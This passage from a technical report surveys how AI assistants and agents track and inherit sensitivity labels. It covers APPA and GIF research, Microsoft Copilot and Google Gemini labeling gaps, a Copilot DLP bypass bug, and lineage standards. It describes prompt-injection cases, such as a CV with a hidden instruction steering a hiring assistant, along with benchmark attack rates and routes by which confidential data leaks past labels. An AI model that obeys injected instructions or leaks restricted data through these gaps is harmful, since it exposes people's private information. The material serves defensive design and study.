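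Suppose the assistant opens the salary file directly and then tries to post in Bob's channel. The software blocks the message, and reading more data can't lift the block because reading only shrinks the reader set. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that in their model such a block can be cleared in only a few ways. If unlabeled data caused the block, an approved program can assign a label within limits fixed in advance. Otherwise, an approved tool can produce a cleaned version, for example with pay figures removed, or someone with the authority can approve that exact message. This approval works once and leaves the assistant's label unchanged. The software tells the assistant which of these options are available, whereas older designs would just refuse the message.

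The agent can also avoid the problem by opening the salary file in a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the agent that starts with the same conversation and label. Only the branch becomes Confidential. When the branch has finished, the agent can discard it or take back a result in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a number within a range, or a choice from a list. Even a yes or no can reveal something about pay, so the company's policy has to set the result's label.

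Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models from 2026 on two benchmarks and saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. With APPA, agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 security tasks, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows. Without enforcement, the same kind of agent completed 90% to 92.5% of Bench-Corp tasks, only a few percentage points more, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

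With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. Without child branches it completed 56.5%, and without the list of recovery routes it completed 35%. Attacks failed in all three versions, but most of the completed tasks depended on these recovery features. However, Bench-Corp has only 20 task designs, and it tests the situations APPA was built to handle.

The paper also compares APPA with two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks and let through 26% to 35% of the attacks. Those configurations had no rules for several things the benchmark tests, such as exact recipients and required approvals, so the results are weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with a policy that covered them.

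APPA requires someone to describe what each tool reads, what it sends and who may see the result, and its guarantees hold only if those descriptions are right. A company can start with some tools undescribed. The software then treats their output as unknown and blocks it at the first check that depends on the missing label, unless an approved program can supply one. Each child branch is also an extra model session, which uses more tokens.

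### GIF: measuring the flow in bits

Unlike these designs, the method in *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the model. The method, called Geometric Information Flow, estimates how much each part of a prompt affected each part of the output.

A language model first converts each input token into an embedding, which is separate from the passage embeddings that a search index stores. GIF slightly changes the embeddings of a *span*, a run of neighbouring tokens such as "€80,000", and measures how much the probabilities of the next output token change. If they hardly change, little information is flowing from the span to that token.

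GIF is meant to measure *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let U be a small random change to the span's embeddings, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ in every direction. Let Y be the output token the model then produces. The mutual information I(U; Y) is zero exactly when Y is independent of U. Calculating it exactly would require averaging the model's output over every possible change, which isn't feasible for a large model.

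GIF therefore replaces the model with a simpler system that behaves almost identically for tiny changes. It needs three ingredients:

- **J**, the Jacobian, is a table of derivatives that shows how a small change to the span moves the model's internal state.
- **W** is the model's own output matrix, which turns that state into a score for every possible next token.
- **F** = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the list of next-token probabilities. It converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. Raising the score of a token that the model would almost never pick has little effect, for example.

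Together they give a matrix A = F^½WJ. The simpler system is a *Gaussian channel*, which multiplies its input by A and adds standard normal noise N:

output = AU + N

Its mutual information has an exact formula, where I is the identity matrix:

flow = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, which measure how strongly the output changes in each independent direction. If no change to the span affects the output, every λᵢ is zero and so is the flow. If τλ is 3 in one direction and 0 in the others, the flow is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

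Štorek and colleagues prove that this formula doesn't understate the true flow when the changes are small:

I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ) + o(τ)

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof compares the changed output with the model's original probabilities instead of the unknown average, which cannot lower the estimate. For small changes, this comparison comes to τ/2 times the sum of the λᵢ. That value differs from the logarithmic formula only by a term of order τ², which the error term absorbs.

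The proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof assumes that near the given prompt, the error of the linear approximation grows no faster than the square of the change to the prompt. The theorem covers one output token at a time, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The Lean check did not verify that any deployed model meets the assumption.

The theorem also doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing €80,000 with €95,000, which swaps whole tokens instead of slightly shifting an embedding. A low score therefore means that the output isn't sensitive to small changes in the span, but the output may still contain information from it. If the model gives "80" a probability close to 1 as the next token, F is close to zero, and the score can be low even though the model is repeating the secret. Comparing spans for the same output token avoids much of this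 problem because F is the same for all of them, and GIF's experiments use rankings.

The software estimates the sum of the λᵢ from a few random probes with a published method called Hutch++, because calculating the full formula would take thousands of backward passes through the model for each output token. The Lean proof assumes that Hutch++'s accuracy guarantee holds. In a test on 150 output tokens, even the setting that used the least compute ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96. The sizes of the scores were less accurate, with a relative error of 63% at that setting and 36% at the one that used the most compute, so a rule such as "block anything above 10 bits" would be risky.

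#### How well GIF finds leaks

In one example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the hiring assistant to recommend him at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the company's hiring criteria and 16 to the rest of the prompt. In another example, an assistant turns private notes into a public comment that includes a neighbour's name but not his address. GIF gives the address a flow of zero, while a method based on the model's attention assigns it 9%.

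Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on three benchmarks with six open models. They report near-perfect recall, meaning that GIF misses very few violations, but recall doesn't measure false alarms. Their more detailed results use AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random run with a violation above a random run without one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With the 50 highest-ranked tokens, GIF averaged 0.91 on AgentDojo and 0.92 on MSB, which both test prompt injection. It averaged 0.75 on AgentDAM, the only one of the three that tests for leaks of private information.

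That is better than the 0.57 for RTBAS, an attention-based method, but it is the weakest of GIF's three results and comes from the test most like the example of Bob and the salary file. About a quarter of the time, GIF would rank a harmless run above one that leaked something. The benchmark's annotations also made the test easier by identifying which input tokens were private.

Some flows are acceptable. If Carol asks for the starting salary, the salary file should influence the answer. Štorek and colleagues therefore pass GIF's findings to an *LLM declassifier*, a language model that decides whether a flow is acceptable. It receives the user's task, the proposed action and the one to three spans with the most influence, and returns "allow" or "deny".

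This worked about as well as showing the same model the entire record of the run, with scores 0.97 to 1.22 times as high. Small models benefited most. With GIF's help, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 matched GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting on the two prompt-injection benchmarks, at less than an eightieth of the cost. With one highlighted span, the declassifier used 63% to 73% fewer tokens than a judge given the entire record. The reduction was only about a fifth on AgentDAM because its records were already short.

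GIF needs access to a model's weights, which companies don't have for most commercial assistants. Štorek and colleagues tested whether a small open model could stand in for the original. They had a model with 0.6 billion parameters estimate the flows in AgentDojo runs of two larger models, one of them 200 times its size. Detection scores changed by less than one percentage point. Using a small model greatly reduces the computation GIF needs and might let a company use it with a closed model. But the theorem then applies to the small model, not the one that wrote the text, and the experiment covered prompt injection, not leaks of private information.

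### Sound and coarse, or precise and estimated

FIDES, APPA and *Flowsh* use *sound* labels, which are never too permissive within the flows each design tracks, as long as the source labels and tool descriptions are right. The drawback is that these designs block some work. GIF can distinguish a sentence that depends on the salary from one that doesn't, but some of its errors would show restricted text to people who shouldn't see it.

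Those errors are hard to undo in derived artifacts. If the software wrongly marks a summary Confidential, Bob loses an hour asking Carol for it. Wrongly marking it Internal is worse, because Bob learns the salary and every memory entry the assistant writes from the summary also starts with the wrong label. An estimate of influence, like a content classifier, is therefore safer to use for tightening a label than for loosening one.

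Siddiqui and colleagues' approach avoids much of this conflict. It uses the estimate only to choose what to leave out of the prompt, and it bases the label on what the model read in the second run. GIF could probably be used for that choice too, since its mistakes would then lower the answer's quality but wouldn't leak restricted content. The approach can't help when the answer needs the restricted file, as Carol's summary does. In that case a person still has to decide whether to lower the label, and could use GIF's ranking to choose which few words to check first.

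## How office assistants label summaries and generated files

Microsoft 365 Copilot labels a new file based on the labels of the files it used, without determining which parts of those files influenced its answer. The result is usually close to the join of those labels.

### What Copilot may read

Suppose Carol opens Word and asks Copilot to draft a planning note from the salary file and the roadmap. Copilot works with her permissions, so it can use both files. For Bob, it could use only the roadmap. Copilot can also use any file the person has open in an Office app, even one on a USB stick.

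If the company's Confidential label encrypts the salary file, Carol also needs the right *usage rights*, which state what each person may do with an encrypted file. Microsoft says Copilot checks two of them: VIEW, which lets a person open the file, and EXTRACT, which lets them copy text out of it. Microsoft in effect treats a summary as a form of copying, so Copilot can summarise the file for Carol only if she has both rights. If she has only VIEW, Copilot can give her a link but no summary, and she can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open.

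The standard Editor permission level includes EXTRACT. So does Outlook's "Encrypt-Only" option, but "Do Not Forward" doesn't. The person who encrypts a file always has all usage rights to it, so if Alice encrypted the salary file herself, Copilot could summarise it for her whatever the settings for others. Copilot can't read files protected with Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for an organisation's most sensitive data.

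An administrator can also write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from summarising anything with a particular label, whether or not the label encrypts the file. Copilot may still point Carol to the file.

### Which label the new file gets

When Copilot writes the note from several files, the note gets the highest-priority label among them and that label's protection settings. Confidential outranks Internal, so Carol's note becomes Confidential, as it would under the join. Like the join, this rule does not account for files that become sensitive only when combined.

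Carol's draft may already have a label. According to Microsoft, the inherited label replaces an existing one only if it is lower, regardless of whether a person, an automatic rule or a default setting applied it. By contrast, Microsoft's other automatic labelling doesn't replace a label that someone chose by hand. If Carol had marked her draft Internal before asking for the pay figures, Copilot would raise it to Confidential.

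Copilot can't apply the label if the draft is read-only, if it has encryption that Carol has no right to change, or if the company hasn't made the label available to her. In those cases Copilot doesn't add the text, so the text doesn't end up in the draft without the label.

Carol can change the label afterwards. Microsoft states that a user can always replace an inherited label, and can remove it unless the organisation requires a label on every file. Inheritance helps if Carol forgets that the note contains pay data, but it doesn't stop her from deliberately marking it Internal, a choice that a US official summarising a classified document doesn't have.

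The priority rule is also weaker than the join when labels restrict different groups. Suppose the company splits Confidential into two labels that encrypt files. Only Alice and Carol can open files labeled "Confidential – Pay", and only Carol and the lawyers can open files labeled "Confidential – Legal". An administrator has to rank one label above the other, although neither is more sensitive. If Legal ranks higher and Carol asks for a note based on the salary file and a legal memo, the note gets the Legal label, so the lawyers can read the pay figures in it. Intersecting the reader sets would leave Carol as the only reader, but Microsoft's documented rule selects one label and doesn't combine the reader lists.

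If the Confidential label doesn't encrypt files, it doesn't stop Carol from sharing the note with Bob.

An answer in Copilot Chat has no label of its own, but Copilot shows the highest-priority label from the data it used in that chat. Microsoft describes this as a way to educate the user about how sensitive the data is. If Carol turns the answer into an editable page, the page inherits the label, but the label has no effect if she types the figure into a message to Bob.

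### Where Copilot loses the label

Inheritance works only if Copilot can find a label on the source and is able to pass it on. In its deployment guidance, as of April 2026, Microsoft documented several cases where one of these steps fails:

| Source | What happens |
|---|---|
| Channel messages or site pages in a team or site labelled Confidential | The items don't take on the label of the team or site, so Copilot has no label to show or pass on |
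| A Teams meeting or chat with a protective label | Copilot doesn't recognise the label, so new content can't inherit it |
| Data from outside Microsoft 365 that arrives through a plugin or connector | Copilot Chat doesn't recognise the labels or encryption the data had there |
| The date, time and recipients of a labelled meeting invitation | Copilot Chat returns them without the label, which covers only the body of the invitation |
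| A file whose author chose the permitted readers, or whose encryption is separate from its label | New content can't inherit the protection, and Copilot doesn't let the user put the material into it |

Only the last of these blocks the material. In the other cases, Carol gets her summary, but it lacks the label applied to the meeting, the site or the outside data.

The gap for teams and sites is probably the easiest to overlook, because an administrator who labels a team Confidential might reasonably expect a summary of its messages to be Confidential too. For documents, the company can set a default label on the library that holds them, so that the files have their own labels. Microsoft considers the connector gap minor because most outside data has no labels, although it names Power BI, its data analysis product, as an exception.

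Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Copilot's replies in Teams follow the label of the meeting or chat. One training unit says they do, but the deployment guidance and another training unit say they don't, and that second unit still listed the limitation in June 2026. It is safer to assume they don't, but a company that depends on these labels should test them.

Copilot can also paraphrase text that a person has no right to copy. If someone encrypts a document separately from its label, Copilot Chat may return its contents to a reader who has the VIEW right but not EXTRACT, the right to copy. Copilot in Edge, Microsoft's browser, can use an encrypted document in the open tab without EXTRACT, unless the company uses data loss prevention (DLP) in the browser. It can also read a password-protected file that the user has already opened in the same app, but Microsoft notes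 that the file Copilot generates doesn't inherit the password.

### When a whole channel sees the answer

Channel Agent is a Teams assistant that answers questions using a channel's files, messages and meetings. It replies in the channel, where all members can read the answer.

Suppose Alice uploads the salary file to the engineering channel and relies on encryption to keep Bob out. Carol asks the agent what the June launch will cost. The agent confirms that Carol has the EXTRACT right and replies in the channel that the launch needs two engineers at €80,000 each. Bob can read the salaries in that reply even though he can't open the file.

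FIDES could block this message by checking the rights of everyone in the channel, whereas Channel Agent checks only Carol's. Microsoft documents this behaviour, the agent warns Carol about the risk, and an administrator can turn the agent off. But a DLP policy can't stop the agent from summarising files with a particular label, though it can stop Copilot from doing so. Administrators also can't stop people from copying the agent's answers, or another channel's agent from using them. The agent doesn't support *information barriers* either. Companies use these to keep certain groups of staff from communicating, for much the same reasons as the Chinese Wall.

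The agent protects new files better than chat replies. In an example from Microsoft, someone asks it to create a Loop component, a small shared document, from a file labelled Confidential\Project Bluebird. That label encrypts the file for the project's members. The component inherits the label and the encryption, so nobody outside the project can open it. If the person asked for the same content in a chat reply, every member of the channel could read it.

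Checking only the permissions of the person who asked is enough when no one else sees the answer. In a shared channel, the agent would have to check every member's permissions, an approach Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue for. It could also post only the part that everyone may read and send the rest privately to the person who asked.

### Wider inheritance in 2026

Microsoft extended label inheritance to meeting records in 2026. Transcripts, recordings and Loop notes can take the label of the meeting they came from, according to Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026). Microsoft planned to release this worldwide in June.

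The feature is off by default. An administrator has to enable it, set up the label to cover both meetings and files, and make the label available to the meeting's organiser. Users may be able to change the inherited label, depending on their permissions.

This should narrow the Teams gap. If a transcript has its own label, Copilot can apply that label to the summary Carol asks for in Word, even if Copilot still can't recognise the label of the meeting itself. The feature covers only the three types of meeting record, not chat messages.

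In a second change, files that Copilot generates now take the highest label among the data they refer to, according to Microsoft's release notes of 1 July, as reported in *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) by Collab365 Spaces, a learning site. If Copilot can't apply a label before someone shares or stores the file, it notifies the user. That may be weaker than the older rule for existing documents, under which Copilot withholds the text. It isn't clear whether the user can still share the unlabelled file. Collab365 Spaces recommends generating a low-risk file from labelled material to check whether the label carries over.

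Labels can also apply to a whole agent. Microsoft says an agent made with Copilot Studio's agent builder inherits the highest label among the files it draws on. If Carol built a planning agent from the salary file and the roadmap, the agent would be Confidential even when someone asked it only for the launch date. This resembles the military rule of giving each program a label.

Companies whose agents use data from outside Microsoft's labelling system need to set their own rules for how outputs inherit labels. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that each development team will otherwise choose its own, and that an agent could then turn labelled content into unlabelled text that DLP policies don't catch. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* calls agents without the right configuration "a label-stripping mechanism".

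### The emails Copilot was supposed to skip

In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails that DLP policies should have kept it from processing. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how such a policy normally works. The author sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose its contents. Microsoft's fix had already reached the author's organisation when the test was run.

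Before the fix, the policy failed for emails in Sent Items and Drafts, but apparently not in other folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February, so the fault lasted at least 20 days for some customers. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know when it began. CPO Magazine reports that it may have affected emails from any time before 20 February.

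Microsoft told Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*) that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the user had written the emails. Microsoft also said that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact", while conceding that Copilot should have excluded the emails. The claim about data protection policies is hard to accept, because even if the policies may have stayed switched on, the software didn't enforce them for two folders. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) describes the incident as a failure of policy enforcement, which fits the facts better.

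Copilot processed emails that the DLP policy was supposed to stop it from processing. Label inheritance didn't cause this failure, because the emails still had their Confidential labels and inheritance determines only how Copilot labels what it writes after reading them. If a user had turned one of the summaries into a Word document and the document had correctly become Confidential, Copilot would still have broken the policy, so a company that tested only inheritance would have missed the problem.

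A company may want to keep material away from an assistant even when the user is allowed to read it. For example, the company might have promised a client not to process the client's data with AI.

Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that data loss prevention (DLP) policies for Copilot would extend to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever people store them. Microsoft's product roadmap (2026) listed this change as launched by mid-July.

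The other control is a setting on the label that stops Office from sending a file's contents to Copilot and similar services. According to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services*, Microsoft is extending this setting to more platforms and to every connected service that analyses the contents of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. The setting also disables features such as text predictions, and administrators can find and change it only through PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool. With either control on the Confidential label, Carol would get no AI summary of the salary file, even for her own use.

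### Google labels by owner and content

Gemini, the assistant in Google Workspace, similarly retrieves only material the user can access. The closest equivalent to EXTRACT is a restriction on downloading, printing and copying. According to Google's *Prevent users from downloading, printing, or copying files*, Gemini can't read a file on behalf of a user who is under this restriction. An administrator can also block Gemini from using files with a certain label, though Google notes that the rule doesn't cover services such as Gemini Enterprise and Gemini in Chrome.

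Google's treatment of new files is quite different from Microsoft's. Google's *Create classification labels for your organization* lists three ways for software to label a file in Drive automatically:

- **Default classification** uses the department or group of the file's owner.
- **DLP rules** look for features of the file, such as particular words or number patterns.
- **AI classification** uses a model to judge the file's contents.

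None of them uses the labels of the files that Gemini read. An administrator can't use DLP rules to make a generated file inherit those labels either, because a rule that applies a label can't have another label as its condition.

If Carol has Gemini write the planning note in Google Docs, the note's label therefore depends on her department and on the text. If an administrator has written a DLP rule for pay figures, it could catch "€80,000" but could easily miss the same information in another form, such as the €160,000 in the memory entry. Google says it checks Gemini's output against the organisation's DLP policies when someone inserts it into an email or document. That check can stop Carol from sending the note outside the company, but only if something in the note matches a policy.

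When the three methods disagree, a DLP rule takes precedence over AI classification, and both take precedence over the default. A file can therefore end up with a lower label than its default. Suppose new files from HR are Confidential by default, and a DLP rule marks anything containing "product roadmap" as Internal. A new HR document about pay for the product roadmap would be labeled Internal. Microsoft's inheritance rule, by contrast, never replaces a higher label with a lower one.

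AI classification might recognise pay data in wording that no DLP rule covers. The version Google describes requires staff to first label at least 100 training files for each possible value. Google opened a beta of a Gemini-based version in August (Google, 2026).

Google says that a draft reply or forward in Gmail inherits the label of the original message. Gemini's software must have a record of which Drive files it retrieved, so Google could presumably pass on their labels in the same way.

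Google's design is more careful than Channel Agent's in one respect, because it takes a document's readers into account before confidential material reaches the text. If people outside the organisation can see the document, Gemini by default doesn't draw on the user's other Drive files or Gmail while working in it. However, the user can change the search settings, and the safeguard doesn't distinguish between colleagues, so it wouldn't stop Bob from seeing the salary.

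Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, answers questions about documents that the user uploads, and it has fewer protections. When Carol adds the salary file from Drive, the product stores a new copy with her notebook data. Google says that the organisation's file-sharing settings don't apply to data in Gemini Notebook and that the product has no DLP integration, so a DLP rule for pay figures wouldn't check its answers. An administrator can keep the salary file out of the notebook by disabling downloading, printing and copying before anyone uploads it.

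## Recording what an artifact was made from

*Lineage* is the record of which sources and intermediate artifacts were used to make a derivative. The company needs this record to find the summary after Alice deletes the salary file. Lineage forms a directed graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever the assistant made from it.

Suppose the assistant wrote the memory entry from the summary, without reopening either file. The running example then has these arrows:

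- salary file → summary, and roadmap → summary
- summary → memory entry
- summary → embedding
- salary file → fine-tuned model, and roadmap → fine-tuned model

Following the arrows forward from the salary file leads to all four derivatives. Together with the file itself, they make up its *lineage closure*. A search for items that list the salary file as a direct input would find only the summary and the model, and would miss the memory entry, which contains the €160,000 figure.

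For a model call, the record needs five things:

| What to record | For Carol's summary | What the company can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everything in the prompt, including the version of each file | Calculate the label and find derivatives later |
| Operation | The instructions the model received | Make the summary again without one of the files |
| Model version | The exact model that wrote the text | Find everything a badly trained model wrote |
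| Time | When the call ran | Work out which permissions applied |
| Person acting | Carol, through the assistant | Check whose access the assistant used |

Ding and colleagues define an item's provenance more briefly, as its source, its timestamp and the transformation that produced it. The software that builds the prompt should write this record, because it has the exact list of files it included.

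### W3C PROV

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such records. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, so Carol and the assistant are both agents in this sense.

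Carol's request would produce five statements:

- The model call *used* the salary file.
- The model call *used* the roadmap.
- The summary *wasGeneratedBy* the model call.
- The model call *wasAssociatedWith* the assistant.
- The assistant *actedOnBehalfOf* Carol.

PROV has no special type for a language model, but the standard lists similar software, a grammar checker, as an example of an agent. An agent can also be an entity with its own provenance, which is useful for the fine-tuned model. If Bob asks the model about the roadmap, the prompt may contain nothing confidential, but the model's weights depend on the salary file, so the answer's lineage has to include the model.

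A sixth statement, that the summary *wasDerivedFrom* the salary file, is harder to justify. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Derivation requires some influence, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish that influence.

Software can record exactly what went into a model's prompt and what came out, but it can only estimate how the inputs influenced the output, for example with GIF. It seems best to store these records separately from the estimates. If the software kept only the estimated derivations, one wrong estimate would remove the summary from the salary file's lineage closure.

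### OpenLineage

OpenLineage, an open-source standard for data pipelines, requires software to report at particular moments, unlike PROV, which is a vocabulary. Each time a job runs, the software must send one event when it starts and another when it completes, aborts or fails. Each event must include its time and identify the software that produced it.

OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility* gives an example in which a job called `process_taxes` reads one table and writes another. The event recording this job names both tables, includes the database query that connects them, and points to a parent run. An agent's session could likewise be recorded as the parent of its model calls.

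A model call fits this format, with the prompt's files as inputs and the summary as output. But the basic event has no field for the model version or for Carol, who asked for the summary. The "producer" field identifies the software that sent the event. A company can add the model version and the requester in a *facet*, a named block of extra metadata, and could use another facet for the sensitivity label. A new facet replaces any earlier one with the same name on the same item, so a later event that lists the summary as Internal would overwrite Confidential.

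Lineage records can also be wrong when one run has several outputs. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* describes a job that reads customer and order data and independently writes a summary of each. If software links every input to every output, it records four connections, two of them false. The facet lets the job list the two real connections.

If a language model writes two bullet points in one call, with both files in its prompt, all four connections are the safe record.

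### The algebra of joint and alternative sources

A list of sources can't show whether a fact needs all of them. Suppose the company keeps its pay scales, launch plans and press announcements in a database. A query looks for launches that add more than €150,000 a year in pay, and returns the June launch. It can reach this result in two ways:

- The salary record S gives €80,000 per engineer and the roadmap record R gives two engineers, which makes €160,000.
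- A press release P states that the June launch will add more than €150,000 a year in pay.

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, write such cases as a formula. Multiplication means that the query used records together, and addition means that there were alternative ways to the same result. The query combines S with R, and then adds the result from P:

provenance(June launch) = S·R + P

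The company can now answer several questions by replacing the letters with values. To see what happens if Alice deletes the salary record, set S to zero:

0·R + P = P

The result survives because the press release is enough to support it. If the company withdraws the press release too, the formula becomes 0·R + 0 = 0, and the result has to be removed.

Labels work the same way, with different operations in place of multiplication and addition. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, takes the maximum label for joint use and the minimum for alternatives. If S is Confidential, R is Internal and P is Public, the calculation is:

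min(max(Confidential, Internal), Public) = min(Confidential, Public) = Public

The join of all three labels would have been Confidential, although anyone can read the same fact in the press release. Reader sets also work this way, with intersection for sources used together and union for alternative sources. Alice and Carol can read the result through S and R, and everyone can read it through P, so the union is everyone.

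In Tannen's version, zero ranks above Top Secret, so a deleted record counts as one that nobody may read. If S is deleted, the label calculation still gives Public.

#### Why a list of sources isn't enough

Green and colleagues give an example with two query results that both depend on the records r and s. Their formulas are:

2r² + rs and 2s² + rs

The first result has three derivations, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s. If someone deletes r, the first result's formula becomes zero and the second's becomes 2s², so only the second result survives. A plain source list would be {r, s} for both results, so it wouldn't show which one survives.

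The method works for any set of values whose addition and multiplication follow the rules of a *commutative semiring*, which are roughly the rules of school algebra without subtraction. For example, order doesn't matter, and multiplication distributes over addition. Database engines rearrange queries to run them faster, and these rules ensure that standard rearrangements don't change the provenance.

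Green and colleagues also prove that the result is the same whether the software puts in the values before or after running the query. The company can therefore store the formula once and recalculate the label whenever a source's label changes, without running the query again. Formulas also combine across steps. If a later query joins the June launch with a bug list B, the new result has the provenance (S·R + P)·B = S·R·B + P·B.

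Tannen reports that storing the formulas added about 30% overhead in a research system called ORCHESTRA. He also notes that, in 2017, it was still unclear how to track negative information, such as a result that depends on a record being absent.

#### Why the formula fails for free text

The database result contains only the name "June launch", which is the same whether it came from the salary record or the press release. A sentence can keep details of the route by which the model reached it. Suppose the assistant has S, R and P in its prompt and writes:

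"At €80,000 each, two new engineers take the June launch past €150,000 a year."

The sentence discloses the €80,000. If someone gave it the provenance S·R + P because the press release supports the claim about the total, the formula would still make the sentence Public and keep it after Alice deletes the salary record.

For text from a single model call, the safe formula is the product of everything in the prompt, S·R·P. The label is Confidential, the same as the join, and setting S to zero removes the sentence. A plus sign is justified only if the assistant could have produced the text, word for word, without the other sources. The software can ensure this by giving the model only the press release. S·R + P is still useful for the underlying fact because it shows that the assistant can write a replacement sentence from P, though it doesn't show that the company can keep the old one.

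### How data platforms pass on tags

Snowflake and Databricks, platforms for storing and processing large tables of business data, can automatically copy a table's tags to tables made from it. A tag can hold a sensitivity label, and a company can attach a *masking policy* to the tag to hide values from people who aren't allowed to see them.

Snowflake's *Automatic tag propagation with user-defined tags* distinguishes a view, which is a saved query that reads the original table, from a table that holds copied data. If Alice changes the tag on the salary table, Snowflake updates the tag it passed to a view but not the tag on a copied table. Raising the salary table's sensitivity label could therefore leave older copies with the lower label.

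When two sources have different values for the same tag, Snowflake by default gives the new table the value "CONFLICT", so that someone can find it and choose a value. An administrator can instead set a fixed value or an order of precedence. If the order runs from most to least restrictive, the new table gets the most restrictive of its sources' values (the join). However, a tag set by hand on the new table overrides any tag from the sources, even if it is less restrictive.

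In Snowflake, tags that a table inherits from its database or folder-like schema don't carry over to derived tables. Copilot has a similar gap, since it doesn't pass a Teams site's label on to text made from the site's messages. Snowflake also provides a tag that stops further propagation to a chosen table, such as one containing only scrambled values, but leaves the table's existing tags in place.

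Databricks more recently added a similar feature that uses lineage to copy a tag to derived tables and columns when a supported operation runs. Databricks announced it as a private preview in *What’s new with Unity Catalog at Data + AI Summit 2026* (2026) and lists it as a beta in *Governed tags*. A separate feature uses AI and text patterns to find sensitive columns and label them by content.

### Where the chain stops

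In September 2026 Snowflake extended its lineage graph to AI agents, so an administrator can trace a path from a table to an agent that may use it (*Data lineage for Cortex Agents*, 2026). Snowflake records this path when someone creates the agent or commits a new version, based on the tools listed in the agent's specification. The path therefore shows what the agent can reach, but not what it read to answer Carol.

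Snowflake's *Data Lineage* also states that no objects currently appear downstream of an agent, so Carol's summary wouldn't be in the graph. Saving the summary in a Snowflake table might not help, because Snowflake can't follow data that one query reads and a separate query writes, as happens when an agent reads rows, composes a sentence and then stores it.

Lineage records can omit a source even for ordinary queries. Suppose someone lists the engineers who earn more than €75,000, taking their names from the staff directory and using the salary table only to select them. The list reveals something about each engineer's salary. But Snowflake leaves a table out of the lineage if the query used it only to filter or match rows, so the list appears to come from the directory alone. The formula from Green and colleagues would include both tables because the query used them jointly.

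Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* describes a graph that extends somewhat further, to versions of machine learning models, the services that run them and the tables where those services log their activity. An investigator could follow it from a model to a log that contains the summary, but the graph alone wouldn't connect an answer in the log to the files in that answer's prompt.

The records may also disappear before the derivatives do. Snowflake keeps lineage for one year and doesn't show deleted tables in its lineage graph. If Alice deletes the salary table before looking for its derivatives, the table she would start from may be missing from the graph. Databricks keeps lineage from September 2024 onwards in its catalogue indefinitely, but the lineage tables that programs can query cover only the last 395 days by default. Renaming a table in Databricks also breaks its lineage.

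Keeping more lineage risks disclosing restricted information. If Bob saw an entry showing that a layoff plan used the salary file, he would learn that the plan exists. Both platforms therefore limit what people can see about items they can't access. Databricks also warns against putting sensitive information in tags, because it stores them as plain text and may copy them around the world.

### Records for training data

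The lineage record for a fine-tuned model needs the same five things as the record for a summary, but the input is a whole dataset. In PROV's terms, the training run used the salary file, the roadmap and an existing base model, and generated a new model version. Snowflake and Databricks can include models in their lineage graphs.

A lineage arrow from a table to a model doesn't show which rows the model was trained on. If the table has 10,000 rows and Alice deletes one, the company needs to know whether that row was in the table when training began and whether the training software filtered it out. That requires a fixed copy of the dataset, or at least a list of its items and their versions. If another model wrote some of the training examples, each of those needs its own lineage. Otherwise an example based on the salary file looks like new text with no source.

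A useful record would also include each item's source and licence, because permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to train on it. A company usually can't trace the base model's training data in this detail, so the base model appears in the graph as a single item with no recorded sources.

If the software ignores such gaps, it in effect gives the unknown items the value 1, which Tannen assigns to data that nobody tracks. Multiplying by 1 leaves a product unchanged, and for labels 1 means Public. If a training set contains the salary file S and a document of unknown origin, the formula is S·1 = S, so the unknown document has no effect on the model's label or on later deletions. A cautious company can give every unknown item its own letter and a restrictive label until someone finds out where it came from.

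## Agent memory and who may read what it derives

An agent writes many of its memories partly from older ones, so a label or source missing from one memory affects everything the agent later derives from it.

### How an agent writes a memory

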